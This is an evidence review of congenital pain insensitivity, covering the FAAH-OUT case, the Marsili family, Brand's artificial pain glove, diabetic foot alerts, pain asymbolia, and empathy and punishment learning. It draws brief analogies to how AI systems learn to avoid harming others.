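The missing DNA lies outside FAAH, so the 2019 report offered only a hypothesis about how its loss weakened the gene. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, tested the idea by cutting the same stretch out of human kidney cells grown in the laboratory. Cells that had lost it from one chromosome had about half the usual amount of FAAH messenger RNA, the copy of the gene from which a cell builds the enzyme.

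The researchers identified two probable reasons. The missing stretch includes an enhancer, a short piece of DNA that boosts the activity of a nearby gene, and deleting the enhancer alone was enough to lower FAAH activity. FAAH-OUT also seems to keep chemical tags called methyl groups away from the region where the cell starts reading FAAH. In the edited cells, the methylated share of that region rose from about 40 to about 65 per cent, and more methylation there tends to shut a gene down. When the researchers instead more than doubled the activity of FAAH-OUT, FAAH activity rose by about 60 per cent. Together, these results make it likely that the deletion affects FAAH.

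The researchers also grew skin cells from Cameron and four other women. Cameron's had less FAAH messenger RNA, and 1,145 genes were at least twice as active or at most half as active as in the others. One of these genes, BDNF, is linked to mood and was about ten times as active. Another, ACKR3, was much less active. It encodes a receptor that removes the body's natural opioids, so its lower activity might leave more of them to dull pain. They suggest that such changes help explain her cheerfulness and lack of pain.

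This part of the study is weaker. Skin cells from any two people differ in many ways, and with only one patient, nobody can tell which differences come from the deletion. The researchers did test one link directly by silencing FAAH in kidney cells. This lowered ACKR3 by about 40 per cent, so that change at least may follow from the loss of FAAH. Experiments on kidney cells can show that the deletion lowers FAAH, but not that this is why Cameron fails to notice a burn, much less why she stays calm in a car accident.

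### Whether the deletion explains her condition

Low FAAH activity may not fully explain Cameron's condition. Mice bred without FAAH feel less pain than other mice, but they still feel some. Cameron seems to feel less than these mice do, even though she presumably has some working enzyme left. Mikaeili and colleagues also point out that a drug that blocks FAAH failed to relieve pain in people with knee arthritis, whereas Cameron's arthritic hip did not hurt at all. Losing much of the enzyme from birth may have effects that an adult cannot get from a drug, or something else about Cameron may contribute.

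The family evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Any variant that Cameron carries on one chromosome and doesn't share with her mother had a one-in-four chance of reaching her son but not her daughter, so thousands of harmless variants must show the same pattern as the deletion. Cameron may have inherited the deletion from her father, who also needed few painkillers, but he has died, and the researchers tested only Cameron, her mother and her children.

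The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reports the most direct challenge in Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*. A Twitter user, @the_megabase, looked for Cameron's combination of variants in UK Biobank, a database of the genes and health of about half a million British volunteers, and found a few people who had it, none of whom were unusually resistant to pain. The user also noted that most claims linking a single gene to a remarkable trait over the past twenty years had turned out to be statistical noise.

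If the check is right, the two variants alone are not enough to make a person like Cameron. But Alexander doesn't say how the user judged resistance to pain, and UK Biobank did not give its volunteers the kind of heat tests that Cameron had. It mostly has medical records and volunteers' answers to questions about aches they had noticed. Cameron might have seemed ordinary on such evidence. She told *The New Yorker*, in a passage that NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* quotes, that she had assumed other people hurt themselves more than she did. A few carriers who needed strong painkillers after surgery would be much better evidence against the claim than a few who reported nothing odd.

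The comparison with failed gene claims is also imperfect. Many of those claims rested on weak correlations between common variants and traits in small groups of people. In Cameron's case, researchers measured the chemical change expected if the gene were responsible, then reproduced part of it in cells. But they lack evidence from other people. Genomics England, which rates how well the evidence ties genes to diseases, gave FAAH-OUT its lowest rating in April 2019, within days of the case report. The rating predates the 2023 experiments, but those added no new patients.

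The 2019 report mentioned another carrier, a Colombian man in a public database of about 2,500 people, whose deletion was similar in size to Cameron's. STV News' *Woman who feels no pain* later called Cameron one of only two people in the world with her mutation, presumably counting her son. The Colombian man lacked the common FAAH variant, and nobody had recorded how much pain he felt. Testing unrelated carriers with heat, as the researchers tested Cameron, would answer more questions than further work on her cells.

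The answer matters for the Far Out Initiative, the small group Alexander was profiling, because it hopes to edit something like Cameron's variants into farm animals. The group is inspired by the philosopher David Pearce's campaign to abolish suffering. Its head, Marcin Kowrygo, told Alexander that the Biobank result worried him, but he cited the mice without FAAH as supporting evidence and had other genetic variants in mind in case this one failed. The mice are fair evidence that low FAAH activity reduces pain somewhat, but they give little reason to expect an edited animal to feel as little as Cameron does.

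### Two accounts of how well she gets by

Alexander presents Cameron as "totally fine and normal" apart from not suffering. He says she has had some very mild accidents with stoves but always seems to work out what is happening in time. The only side effect he reports is that her wounds heal without scars.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen describes the same woman very differently in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that includes a general theory of why pain has to hurt. According to Branwen, she regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework. She broke her arm roller-skating as a child and did not seek treatment until the bone had set at an odd angle. As an adult, she put off treatment for her hip, and later her hand, until it was almost too late. Branwen says her son often scalds his mouth on hot food and drinks.

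The case report supports Branwen on the burns. Cameron realised too late that she was being burned, because flesh that smells of burning is already damaged. Alexander's claim about healing matches what she told the doctors, but the scars they saw on her arms and hands contradict it. He also leaves out her memory lapses. Later interviews agree with the report. The Inverness Courier's *Why does Highland woman feel no pain?* says she ended up covered in burns from cooking on her Aga, a cast-iron range that stays hot all day. In an interview quoted in The Week's *Gene mutation means Scottish woman feels no pain*, she joked about the burns: "I'm vegan, so the smell is pretty obvious". The New York Times says she often relies on her husband to tell her when she is bleeding, bruised or burned.

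The evidence about her joints is less clear. Her hip and thumb were in a bad state by the time surgeons operated, and pain would probably have sent her to a doctor sooner. Branwen also suggests that she may have damaged the joints so badly because they did not hurt. That would fit the joint damage seen in people with CIP, but arthritis of the hip and thumb is also common in women of her age who feel pain normally, so nobody can say how her joints would have aged if they had hurt. The only fracture the case report mentions is a painless break of the left wrist, which may be the childhood fracture.

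Branwen also cites the theft of her savings by foster children she took in as evidence that her condition harms her. The theft could reflect a lack of wariness, but people who feel pain also get robbed by those they trust, and a single theft is weak evidence about the effects of her genes.

Alexander's account of her life as a whole is better supported. She worked with difficult pupils as a special education teacher and, he says, had a reputation for kindness and patience. When the geneticists saw her in her late sixties, she was fit and active, took no regular medicine and had no illness except arthritis. The case report mentions no amputations, bitten tongue or lost fingertips. The nine Maltese patients with CIP, who were about half her age on average, had already had about 14 operations each.

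Her insensitivity to pain has led to burns and perhaps joint damage, but much less harm than most people with CIP suffer. She may also be luckier than others with the same condition. Doctors came across her because she lived long enough to need an operation on an arthritic thumb, and geneticists would probably never have studied someone like her who died in an accident at 20.

### The Marsili family, who feel pain briefly

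Six members of an Italian family, the Marsilis, also have a condition mild enough that they lead ordinary lives. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* (Habib, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2017) describes a grandmother, her two daughters and three grandchildren. When they break a bone, they feel pain for a few seconds at most and keep using the limb. They often notice burns only when they see them. Alexander is wrong to call the family immune to pain, since they feel headaches and back pain fully and found childbirth painful.

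The researchers injected one of the daughters in the forearm with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. She felt intense pain at once, but it vanished within 50 to 60 seconds, which the researchers thought unusual.

A Marsili may feel brief pain without the lasting soreness that makes other people rest an injury. Smithsonian magazine's *The Family That Feels Almost No Pain* reports that Letizia Marsili crashed while skiing and felt a jolt of pain in her shoulder. It passed, so she skied another 18 miles. That evening her fork and knife kept slipping from her hand, and an X-ray the next day showed that the shoulder was broken. In an interview carried by Loop Vanuatu, she said that one of her sons had fallen off his bicycle, broken an elbow without realising it and ridden nine more miles. Her other son, a footballer, had many tiny fractures in both ankles. The 2017 study found no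 joint abnormalities in the family, so either the ankle damage came later or the examination missed it.

A few seconds of pain may be enough to make a child stop biting a finger, which could be why the Marsilis have escaped the worst injuries of CIP. But it is not enough to stop someone from putting weight on a broken bone. This interpretation is tentative because it is based on six people, their sensitivity to heat and cold varies a great deal, and they sweat little or not at all.

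The genetic evidence is firmer for the Marsilis than for Cameron. All six affected relatives carry the same variant in ZFHX2, a gene active in the nerve cells that detect damage. They share only one other new variant in the protein-coding parts of their genomes, which software predicted to be harmless. The researchers bred mice with the equivalent ZFHX2 mutation, and those mice were less sensitive to pain. A comparable test of Cameron's case would use mice carrying both of her variants.

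### Forgetting fear faster

SCN9A disease usually doesn't affect the patient's mind. Cameron's condition probably has broader effects, because FAAH is active in many parts of the nervous system, including the amygdala, a part of the brain central to fear, and sensory nerve cells outside the spinal cord.

Habib and colleagues cite a 2015 study of the common FAAH variant that Cameron shares with her mother and daughter. Human carriers and mice given the human variant showed less anxious behaviour than others, and their learned fears faded more readily when nothing bad followed the cue, a process called extinction. The effect in people cannot be dramatic, since nearly half the population carries the variant. But most carriers feel pain normally, so a change in FAAH can affect how readily a learned fear fades even when the pain that caused it was normal.

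Suppose, using invented numbers, that two cooks burn themselves on a hot stove and each is left with a fear of 10 on some scale. Each then passes the stove safely ten times. If each safe pass removes a tenth of the first cook's remaining fear, she ends with about 3.5. If each removes a fifth of the second cook's, she ends with about 1.1. The second cook is more likely to get careless and burn herself again, even though both burns hurt equally.

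Cameron probably has less FAAH activity than people with the common variant alone, so her fears may fade faster than theirs. Raising anandamide impairs short-term memory in animals, and a person who forgets where she put her keys may also forget that a pan is hot. Her burns could come from feeling too little pain, losing her fear of the stove too soon, forgetting that it is on, or all three.

To begin separating these explanations, researchers could pair a coloured light with a sudden loud noise, which startles people without relying on pain, and then show Cameron the light alone until she stopped reacting. If she learned to fear the light as quickly as other people but lost the fear sooner, her burns may result partly from losing fear quickly, as well as from missing pain.

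## What people use in place of pain

Jo Cameron can smell her skin burning, but most people with SCN9A disease have no sense of smell, so they rely on what adults teach them, what they can see, regular checks of the body, protective shoes and people who keep an eye on them. A person who learns of a danger in one of these ways still has to act on it, which is often harder than learning of it.

### Teaching and the sight of blood

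Cox and colleagues describe a British girl with SCN9A disease who, at one year, had scars from biting her fingers, scarred toes and an ulcer on her tongue. By five, she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She still did not react normally to painful events, but the sight of blood upset her.

The girl's distress at the sight of blood may have given her a reason to follow what she was taught. A child who hates the sight of blood and bites through her skin gets an unpleasant result within seconds, much as she would from pain. If that helped her stop, she still learned from an aversive signal, though a different one from pain. However, Cox and colleagues do not mention whether the distress began before she stopped biting, and she may have picked it up from worried adults. Many children also stop chewing their fingers by that age without much teaching.

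Blood is a limited substitute for pain because it appears only once the skin has broken. It doesn't help people notice a scald, a worn joint or a fracture like the one in the girl's foot.

Some children ask other people whether an injury hurts. Jahn and Steinberg (2020), in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*, retell a 1955 magazine story about Richard M., an eight-year-old who had felt no pain since birth. He held out a bleeding hand to his father and asked whether it hurt. His father could judge from the wound how much it ought to hurt, but asking only worked if Richard noticed the blood and an adult was nearby.

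*The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes a girl called Tanya, whose parents could not teach her to stop biting her fingers. Paul Brand, a surgeon who spent most of his career treating leprosy, examined her when she was four at the US national leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. She did not have leprosy, but had felt no pain since birth. At about 18 months she had bitten off the tip of a finger, and her mother found her happily painting with the blood. Her parents spent months trying to convince her not to bite, but she laughed when they spanked her. She discovered that if she raised a finger to her teeth and pretended to bite, they gave her whatever she wanted.

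Differences other than teaching may explain why the British girl fared better than Tanya. Tanya was much younger when her parents started teaching her, and nobody knows which form of CIP she had, since the book came out three years before researchers found the first CIP gene. Brand thought she was healthy apart from feeling no pain, but some forms, such as NTRK1 disease, often make children impulsive and therefore harder to teach.

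### Checks, shoes and supervision

Tanya's mother checked her daughter's feet every evening and often found a new wound. Tanya would step on a nail or a tack and not bother to pull it out. A daily check can catch a wound like this before an infection spreads, but by then the child may have walked on the nail for hours. Checking the skin also misses strained joints. Tanya did not limp after twisting her ankle, so she twisted it repeatedly, and by the time Brand saw her it had dislocated completely.

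The evidence for checks is better in people with diabetes, which often destroys feeling in the feet. John Davidson ran a clinic in Atlanta that treated more than 10,000 diabetic patients a year. He had seen few foot injuries there and doubted Brand's view that the loss of pain caused most of them. To find out, he hired a podiatrist and had every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. Within a few months he learned that 150 of his patients had undergone amputations in the previous year, mostly without his knowledge. Patients had been walking into his office on open ulcers and not mentioning them because the ulcers didn't hurt. According to Brand and Yancey, the inspections soon halved the clinic's amputation rate. The clinic had no comparison group, but a reduction of that size is plausible because surgeons had been seeing these sores only once they were badly infected.

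Protective shoes spread the load on the foot even if the wearer notices nothing, but only while they are worn. *The Potential Role of Sensors, Wearables and Telehealth in the Remote Management*, a review of technology for diabetic feet, counts eight randomised trials of pressure-relieving shoes or insoles, of which only four found fewer ulcers. In one trial with no significant benefit overall, people who wore their custom-made shoes for 80 per cent of their time on their feet had half as many ulcers as the control group. People who wear their shoes that much are probably more careful with their feet in other ways too, so the shoes may not explain the whole difference. Many people wear them less. *Preventing foot ulceration in diabetes* describes a trial that recorded use with a temperature sensor inside the shoe, in which only 35 of the 85 people in the treatment group and 42 of the 86 in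 the control group wore their shoes as intended.

Tanya refused to wear proper shoes. She tore off her bandages when she was angry, and once ripped open a plaster cast with her bare fingers. At eleven she was living in an institution and had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

Brand still came to think that children like her usually did better under close supervision in an institution than outside one. Supervision has limits too. One of his patients at Carville, James, had also felt no pain since birth and had already lost parts of both legs. Not long after Brand had urged his patients who felt no pain to think all day about how they might be hurting themselves, he found James straddling a hot car engine on his stumps, leaning his whole weight on a sharp-edged wrench.

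The death of Jane, a Canadian student with CIP, prompted that lecture. Her neurologist described her as usually very careful, but supposed that she had panicked when her car slid into a ditch one winter. She tried to lift the car to get a mat under the wheel, heard a crack and lost strength. Once she had freed the car, she drove straight to hospital, where an X-ray showed a broken back. She had used her hearing and good sense in place of pain, but too late to prevent the injury. Like some other people with CIP, she couldn't sweat properly, and she became so hot in her plaster cast that she tore it off. The bone healed badly and later cut through her spinal cord. She died at 20 of a urinary infection that she could not feel.

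Even a little real sensation can protect someone well. Pedro, a leprosy patient at Carville, had feeling in only one roughly nickel-sized spot on the edge of his left hand. He reached for things with that edge first, and he tested a cup of coffee with the spot before picking it up. He had not damaged the hand in 15 years. Brand hoped to give other patients something similar electronically.

### Brand's artificial pain system

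Brand's team won federal money to develop what the application called a practical substitute for pain. Engineers at Louisiana State University built metal pressure sensors smaller than a shirt button, and the team put several into a glove and a sock for leprosy patients to wear.

The sensors did not reliably distinguish danger from ordinary use, since a grip that is safe on a fork is dangerous on broken glass. Living tissue also changes its sensitivity. Brand estimates that inflammation makes an infected finger ten times more sensitive, which is why a sore thumb always seems to be getting knocked. The sensors had fixed thresholds, so they could not adjust for a foot that had already walked several miles. They cost about $450 each, wore out in a week or two and gave false alarms when they short-circuited. Patients soon worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

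Even when the sensors worked, wearers often ignored the warnings. In the first version, a device like a hearing aid hummed at normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at serious danger. Because the glove was often wrong, a patient who heard the noise while turning a screwdriver too hard would assume it was another false alarm and keep turning. Blinking lights worked no better than sound.

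The team reluctantly decided that the signal had to hurt. Leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body, so they taped an electric coil to the patient's armpit to give a harmless but painful shock whenever the sensors detected danger. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules and did not connect them with danger to their hands.

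Brand gave up hope while watching Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, repair a motorcycle. Charles put his weight behind a wrench to free a rusted bolt, and the shock made him jerk back. He studied the bolt, reached into his shirt and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. The team abandoned the project after spending five years and more than a million dollars on it.

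Brand concluded that no warning system could work if the patient was free to switch it off. Stopping work was inconvenient at once, whereas the injury lay in the future, so patients overrode the warning when it suited them. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that pain has to intrude on people's plans because they plan too badly to be trusted with an off switch. People can still act in spite of pain, as they do when they hold out an arm for a vaccination, but it keeps hurting for as long as they do.

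The story of Charles fits this account, but it doesn't show that a shock is worse than pain at changing behaviour. The shock did stop him. But he had learned to avoid the shock itself, and disconnecting a wire was easier than leaving the bolt alone. People with working nociceptors also block pain when they can. Brand describes a basketball player, Bob Gross, whose team doctor injected a painkiller into his badly injured ankle before a game. A bone in the ankle broke with an audible snap, and Gross ran up and down the court twice before he collapsed.

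Brand also does not report how many injuries his volunteers had with and without the glove. A glove that its wearer switches off once a day might still prevent some wounds while it is on.

### Alerts for people with diabetes

In *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019) later counted injuries in people who wore a similar device. They recruited 90 people from two British clinics who had diabetes, nerve damage and a recent ulcer on the sole of a foot. All wore insoles that measured pressure throughout the day. The researchers randomly chose some to receive smartwatch alerts when the pressure was abnormal, with instructions for relieving it, while the others received no alerts.

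Over 18 months, the group without alerts had ten ulcers in 8,638 person-days, or about 0.42 per person per year. The group with alerts had four in 11,835 person-days, or about 0.12 per person per year, which is 71 per cent lower.

The result is encouraging but uncertain. Only 58 of the 90 people completed the trial, and with 14 ulcers in total, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 91 per cent. The reported 71 per cent reduction is based on the number of ulcers, and some patients had more than one, although Manchester Metropolitan University (2019) described it as a fall in recurrence in patients. Six of the 26 people without alerts developed at least one ulcer, compared with four of the 32 who received alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The maker of the insoles also paid for part of the trial.

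Using the system well seemed to matter. Among the 40 people who did, those with alerts had 86 per cent fewer ulcers than those without. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for shoes, because people who follow instructions about a smartwatch probably follow other medical advice too.

Other researchers have asked patients to take the temperature of their feet at home, because inflamed tissue warms up before the skin breaks. *Efficacy of at home monitoring of foot temperature for risk reduction*, a 2022 review, summarises a 2007 trial by Lavery and colleagues in which 8.5 per cent of the 59 people who did this developed an ulcer, against 29.3 per cent of the control group. Of the 59, 38 found a hot spot, and they responded by walking about 1,700 fewer steps a day on average. The temperature group was also more likely to contact the study nurse with a worry. Of those who developed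 an ulcer despite having a thermometer, 80 per cent had not kept up the measurements, but this was only about four people out of five.

*A pilot study testing the feasibility of skin temperature monitoring*, a later and smaller trial, instead found no difference in ulcers, even though patients measured their feet very faithfully. This time the two groups contacted the nurse equally often. The thermometers may have helped in 2007 because people walked less and asked for help, and taking readings may do little without those responses. The pilot was too small to be conclusive.

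If alerts do help people with diabetes, several differences may explain why they failed at Carville. The diabetes alerts are easier to obey. Someone whose watch buzzes can shift their weight or sit down for a few minutes, whereas Charles would have had to leave his motorcycle in pieces. The watch also shows people what to do, and everyone in the insole trial had recently had an ulcer and knew what another would mean. Both these patients and Brand's leprosy patients had felt pain for most of their lives and remembered it, so that memory doesn't explain the difference. Finally, Brand expected something close to full protection, while the insole trial would have counted as a success even if people had ignored many of the alerts.

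The alerts may also have worked partly because people disliked them. *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures* (Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes another 18-month randomised trial. *Stepping Forward*, a 2024 review, reports that the two groups' pressures became clearly different only after 16 weeks. By then, people in the alert group had learned to relieve the pressure early to avoid the alert. This is avoidance learning, with an annoying alert in place of a shock. The insole trials are therefore weak evidence that neutral information about damage is enough. They are weaker still as evidence about a toddler with CIP, who would have to dislike the buzzing before she could learn from it.

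### Detecting damage without minding it

People with pain asymbolia come close to having a working damage sensor without the urge to act on it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in Vienna in 1928. As Jahn and Steinberg recount, Anna H. was a 73-year-old shop assistant whose speech and ability to carry out movements were impaired by a stroke. Doctors pricked, hit and pinched her all over her body, held a flame to her finger and burned a magnesium wire in front of her eyes. Sometimes she twitched or rubbed the spot, but she never tried to get away. She lifted her skirt to offer them a place on her thigh that they had already pricked, and thanked them for hurting her. When they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, she stayed friendly. She also injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

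By 1930 Schilder had studied eleven cases. One woman complained that a pinprick hurt, then smiled and held out her other fingers. Because these patients ignored threats as well as pain, Schilder thought "danger asymbolia" would also be a fair name for the condition. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) lists other examples from the early reports. Some patients put their fingers into flames. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did nothing and was almost run over.

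Marcelo Berthier and colleagues tested six patients more systematically in 1988. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, give the measurements for three of them, who received an electric current of increasing strength. They first called it painful at a fairly normal level, 5.1 milliamps on average compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between that level and the level they found intolerable was more than seven times as wide as in the healthy group. None of the six pulled away from painful stimuli, and five did not react to spoken threats. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes the researchers' impression that the patients "seemed incapable of learning appropriate escape or protective behaviors".

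Bain notes that these patients appear to be even worse at learning what to avoid than people who feel no pain. If so, minding damage may matter more than having nerves that detect it. The British girl feels nothing when her teeth break the skin, but she minds the blood, and adults can use that to teach her what to avoid. Anna H., by contrast, felt the needle but offered another place to put it.

However, asymbolia seems to remove more than the unpleasantness of pain. Someone who merely found pain neutral would still get out of the way of a lorry. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On this view, their failure to learn is poor evidence about someone who stopped minding pain but still wanted to avoid injury.

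The evidence is also thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. Many of these patients had trouble with language, which makes their remarks about pain hard to interpret. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind therefore doubt that what these patients feel is pain. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no language trouble and did describe pain. The dispute makes little difference to whether detecting damage is enough for self-protection, because both sides accept that the patients could tell a normally painful stimulus from a harmless one, and the patients still failed to protect themselves.

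The size of the brain injuries is a more serious problem. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. Some patients may therefore have failed to learn because they could no longer understand a warning or plan a movement. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* also reports that no later study has reproduced the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula.

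### Self-harm on a psychiatric ward

All these substitutes depend on the person at risk or a carer wanting to prevent the injury. *When Pain Cannot Protect* (Rangith, 2026) describes a woman in her early twenties who had SCN9A disease, autistic traits and emotionally unstable personality disorder, a condition of intense, shifting emotions that often involves self-harm. Doctors admitted her to an acute psychiatric ward after an overdose and repeated self-harm. She harmed herself in minor ways on the ward but still had access to sharp objects and boiling water. She then scalded herself so badly that she needed treatment in a specialist burns unit.

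The patient showed very little sign of pain while staff examined and dressed her wound. Rangith argues that psychiatric wards rely on pain without acknowledging it. Staff expect pain to deter patients from going further, and they partly judge an injury's seriousness by the patient's distress. With this patient they had neither, and they were slow to recognise how badly she was hurt.

Rangith proposes safeguards that would work whether or not a patient feels pain. Staff should restrict access to hazards early and keep it restricted, even if the first injuries look minor. They should regularly record every mark on the patient's body, and check wounds and physical health on a schedule instead of waiting for a complaint. Rangith also recommends prioritizing control of psychotic symptoms. This woman heard voices, although Rangith attributes them to her personality disorder and autism rather than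 a psychotic illness.

A single case cannot show that she harmed herself more severely because she felt no pain. Patients who feel pain also injure themselves badly, and boiling water is dangerous for anyone on a ward who is self-harming. The argument for scheduled checks is stronger, because a patient who feels no pain may not know that she has a wound to report.

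## Whether people who feel no pain avoid hurting others

CIP removes a signal about damage to a person's own body, whereas people most want AI systems to avoid harming others. When a language model explains how to make a poison, the explanation can harm people but not the model. An agent can learn to avoid harming itself without learning to avoid harming others. A penalty for touching a hot plate can teach a robot to keep its own hand away, but it doesn't teach the robot to avoid pressing someone else's hand onto the plate.

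An injury to one person doesn't activate another person's nociceptors, so a toddler learns that biting her brother is wrong from his crying and her parents' anger, whether or not she has CIP. CIP might still make this harder to learn. According to one popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with the brain circuits that produce their own. If so, a child who has never felt pain should struggle to recognise it in her brother, and perhaps to care about it. A fictional example is the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon.

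### Judging pain without having felt it

Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris, and two colleagues tested twelve people with CIP in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). None grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked, pressed and pinched them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50°C to their limbs and faces. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, the patients and a large comparison group then rated how much various situations would hurt, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged how much pain people were in from their facial expressions. Finally, they watched clips of accidents from a comedy website, such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle, and rated the victim's pain from 1 to 10. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear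 them cry out.

The patients and the comparison group gave similar ratings of other people's pain in the described situations and recognized pain in faces about equally well. The patients' ratings of the accident clips were lower on average and varied more from person to person, and the accidents upset them less.

People with CIP hear all their lives that drilling a tooth hurts, so they can answer a questionnaire about pain from general knowledge. A grimace also shows pain directly. With the clips, they had to work out how much a fall hurt from the fall alone. A gymnast who lands badly may have no visible wound, and someone who has had similar falls without feeling anything has little reason to wince.

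The researchers also gave everyone a questionnaire about how strongly they tend to share other people's feelings. The patients scored about as high as the comparison group. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the clips, but the comparison group showed no such pattern. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they are empathic enough to make up for the missing experience. That is plausible, but twelve people is a small sample for a correlation, and the study can't show whether empathy made the patients notice more pain or noticing more pain made them describe themselves as empathic.

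A few people with CIP have felt some kind of pain. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a patient whose only pain had been a headache, and relates the case to the physical pain some people feel after losing someone they love.

### Brain responses to other people's pain

Danziger and two other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 people with CIP and 13 without it as they looked at images of faces in pain and of injuries, such as a finger caught in shears. *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that usually respond to a person's own pain, became active in both groups. Danziger had expected "a huge difference between the two groups", according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*.

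If these regions worked by replaying the viewer's own pain, they should have been inactive in people who have never felt pain. The researchers suggested that the activity instead reflects how unpleasant the scene is to look at. The same regions also respond to grief and social exclusion, which people with CIP do experience and may have drawn on to understand physical pain.

Stronger activity in the two regions went with more bodily arousal in the comparison group, but not in the patients. In the patients only, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take someone else's perspective. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, identifies these as parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex. Danziger told Science News that the patients' empathy was "far from automatic". This fits the earlier experiment, in which empathy also mattered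 more for the patients' judgements. However, the researchers could not measure the amygdala because nearby bone interfered with the scan, so people without CIP may still simulate pain there.

Gerrans reports something similar in people born without a limb. When they see someone else's corresponding limb being hurt, brain regions linked to emotional empathy respond, and they seem to infer what the other person feels instead of sharing the sensation.

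People with CIP have had a lifetime to develop other ways of understanding pain, so their results may not tell us how empathy works in everyone else. Other researchers have therefore temporarily reduced pain in people who normally feel it. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, a hypnotic suggestion that dulled people's own pain also dulled their brains' response to other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, researchers put a sham painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people and predicted less empathy for injuries to right hands than to left ones. The gel reduced pain in the treated hand, but neither ratings nor brain activity showed the predicted drop in empathy. Hypnosis may blunt emotional reactions in general, which would explain the hypnosis result without any simulation of others'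 pain.

### What a brain scan can show about pain

Many researchers call the brain regions that respond to painful stimuli the "pain matrix", and some have proposed using them to diagnose pain or test painkillers. *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) reports brain scans of two people with SCN9A disease and four people of similar age without it. A tip 0.2 millimetres wide pressed the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time, with a force equal to the weight of about 47 grams.

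On a scale from 0 to 10, the two patients rated the strength of the sensation at 4.6 on average, and the other participants rated it at 4.4. The other participants rated their pain at 3.2, whereas the patients felt none. Yet the pain matrix, a set of brain regions usually active during pain, responded in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The patients' sense of touch was intact, so these regions may respond to any sensation that grabs attention.

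With only two patients, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference. The neuroscientist André Mouraux said in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that he would be more cautious if this were the only evidence, but in 2011 his own group had found similar activity in healthy people whether or not the stimulus was painful. Tor Wager, another neuroscientist, objected that Salomons and colleagues should have made the stimulus gradually stronger and compared how brain activity rose in each group. He thinks particular patterns of activity within the pain matrix are specific to pain, even if the regions as a whole are not. Some later work supports a degree of specialisation. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* reports a region that responds more to how painful heat is than to how much attention it attracts.

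*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient still felt pain and pulled away from it, and sometimes suffered more than other people would. So neither activity in these regions nor damage to them is enough to tell whether someone is in pain. Salomons told Scientific American that the most dangerous use of brain scans would be to rule out pain.

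These results also limit what anyone can conclude from Danziger's scans. When the insula responds as a person with CIP looks at a picture of a crushed finger, the person may be distressed or just startled. The patients' reports of their own feelings are better evidence that they care.

### People who feel pain but learn poorly from punishment

Having felt pain is not enough to stop someone from hurting others. People with psychopathy can feel pain, yet this personality disorder combines callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. It affects about 1 per cent of people and up to 25 per cent of prisoners.

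One long-standing explanation of psychopathy is that psychopathic people do not learn properly from punishment. In the 1950s the psychologist David Lykken found that they reacted less to a cue that had come with electric shocks, and were worse at avoiding responses that brought a shock. Later researchers mostly studied passive avoidance, or learning to withhold a response that brings punishment. In a typical task, symbols appear on a screen one at a time. Pressing a key wins points for some symbols and loses points for others, and the player must learn by trial and error when not to press. Several early studies found that psychopathic offenders kept pressing for the losing symbols more often than other people did. According to *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, this problem appears mainly in psychopathic people who have little anxiety.

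Other studies have not clearly reproduced this finding. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* compared non-offenders with two groups of violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder, one with psychopathy and one without. Both offender groups tended to press for losing symbols more often than the non-offenders, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Even a real difference would not be specific to psychopathy, because offenders without psychopathy showed the same tendency. Participants made fewer of these errors as the task went on, and the size of the penalty made no clear difference.

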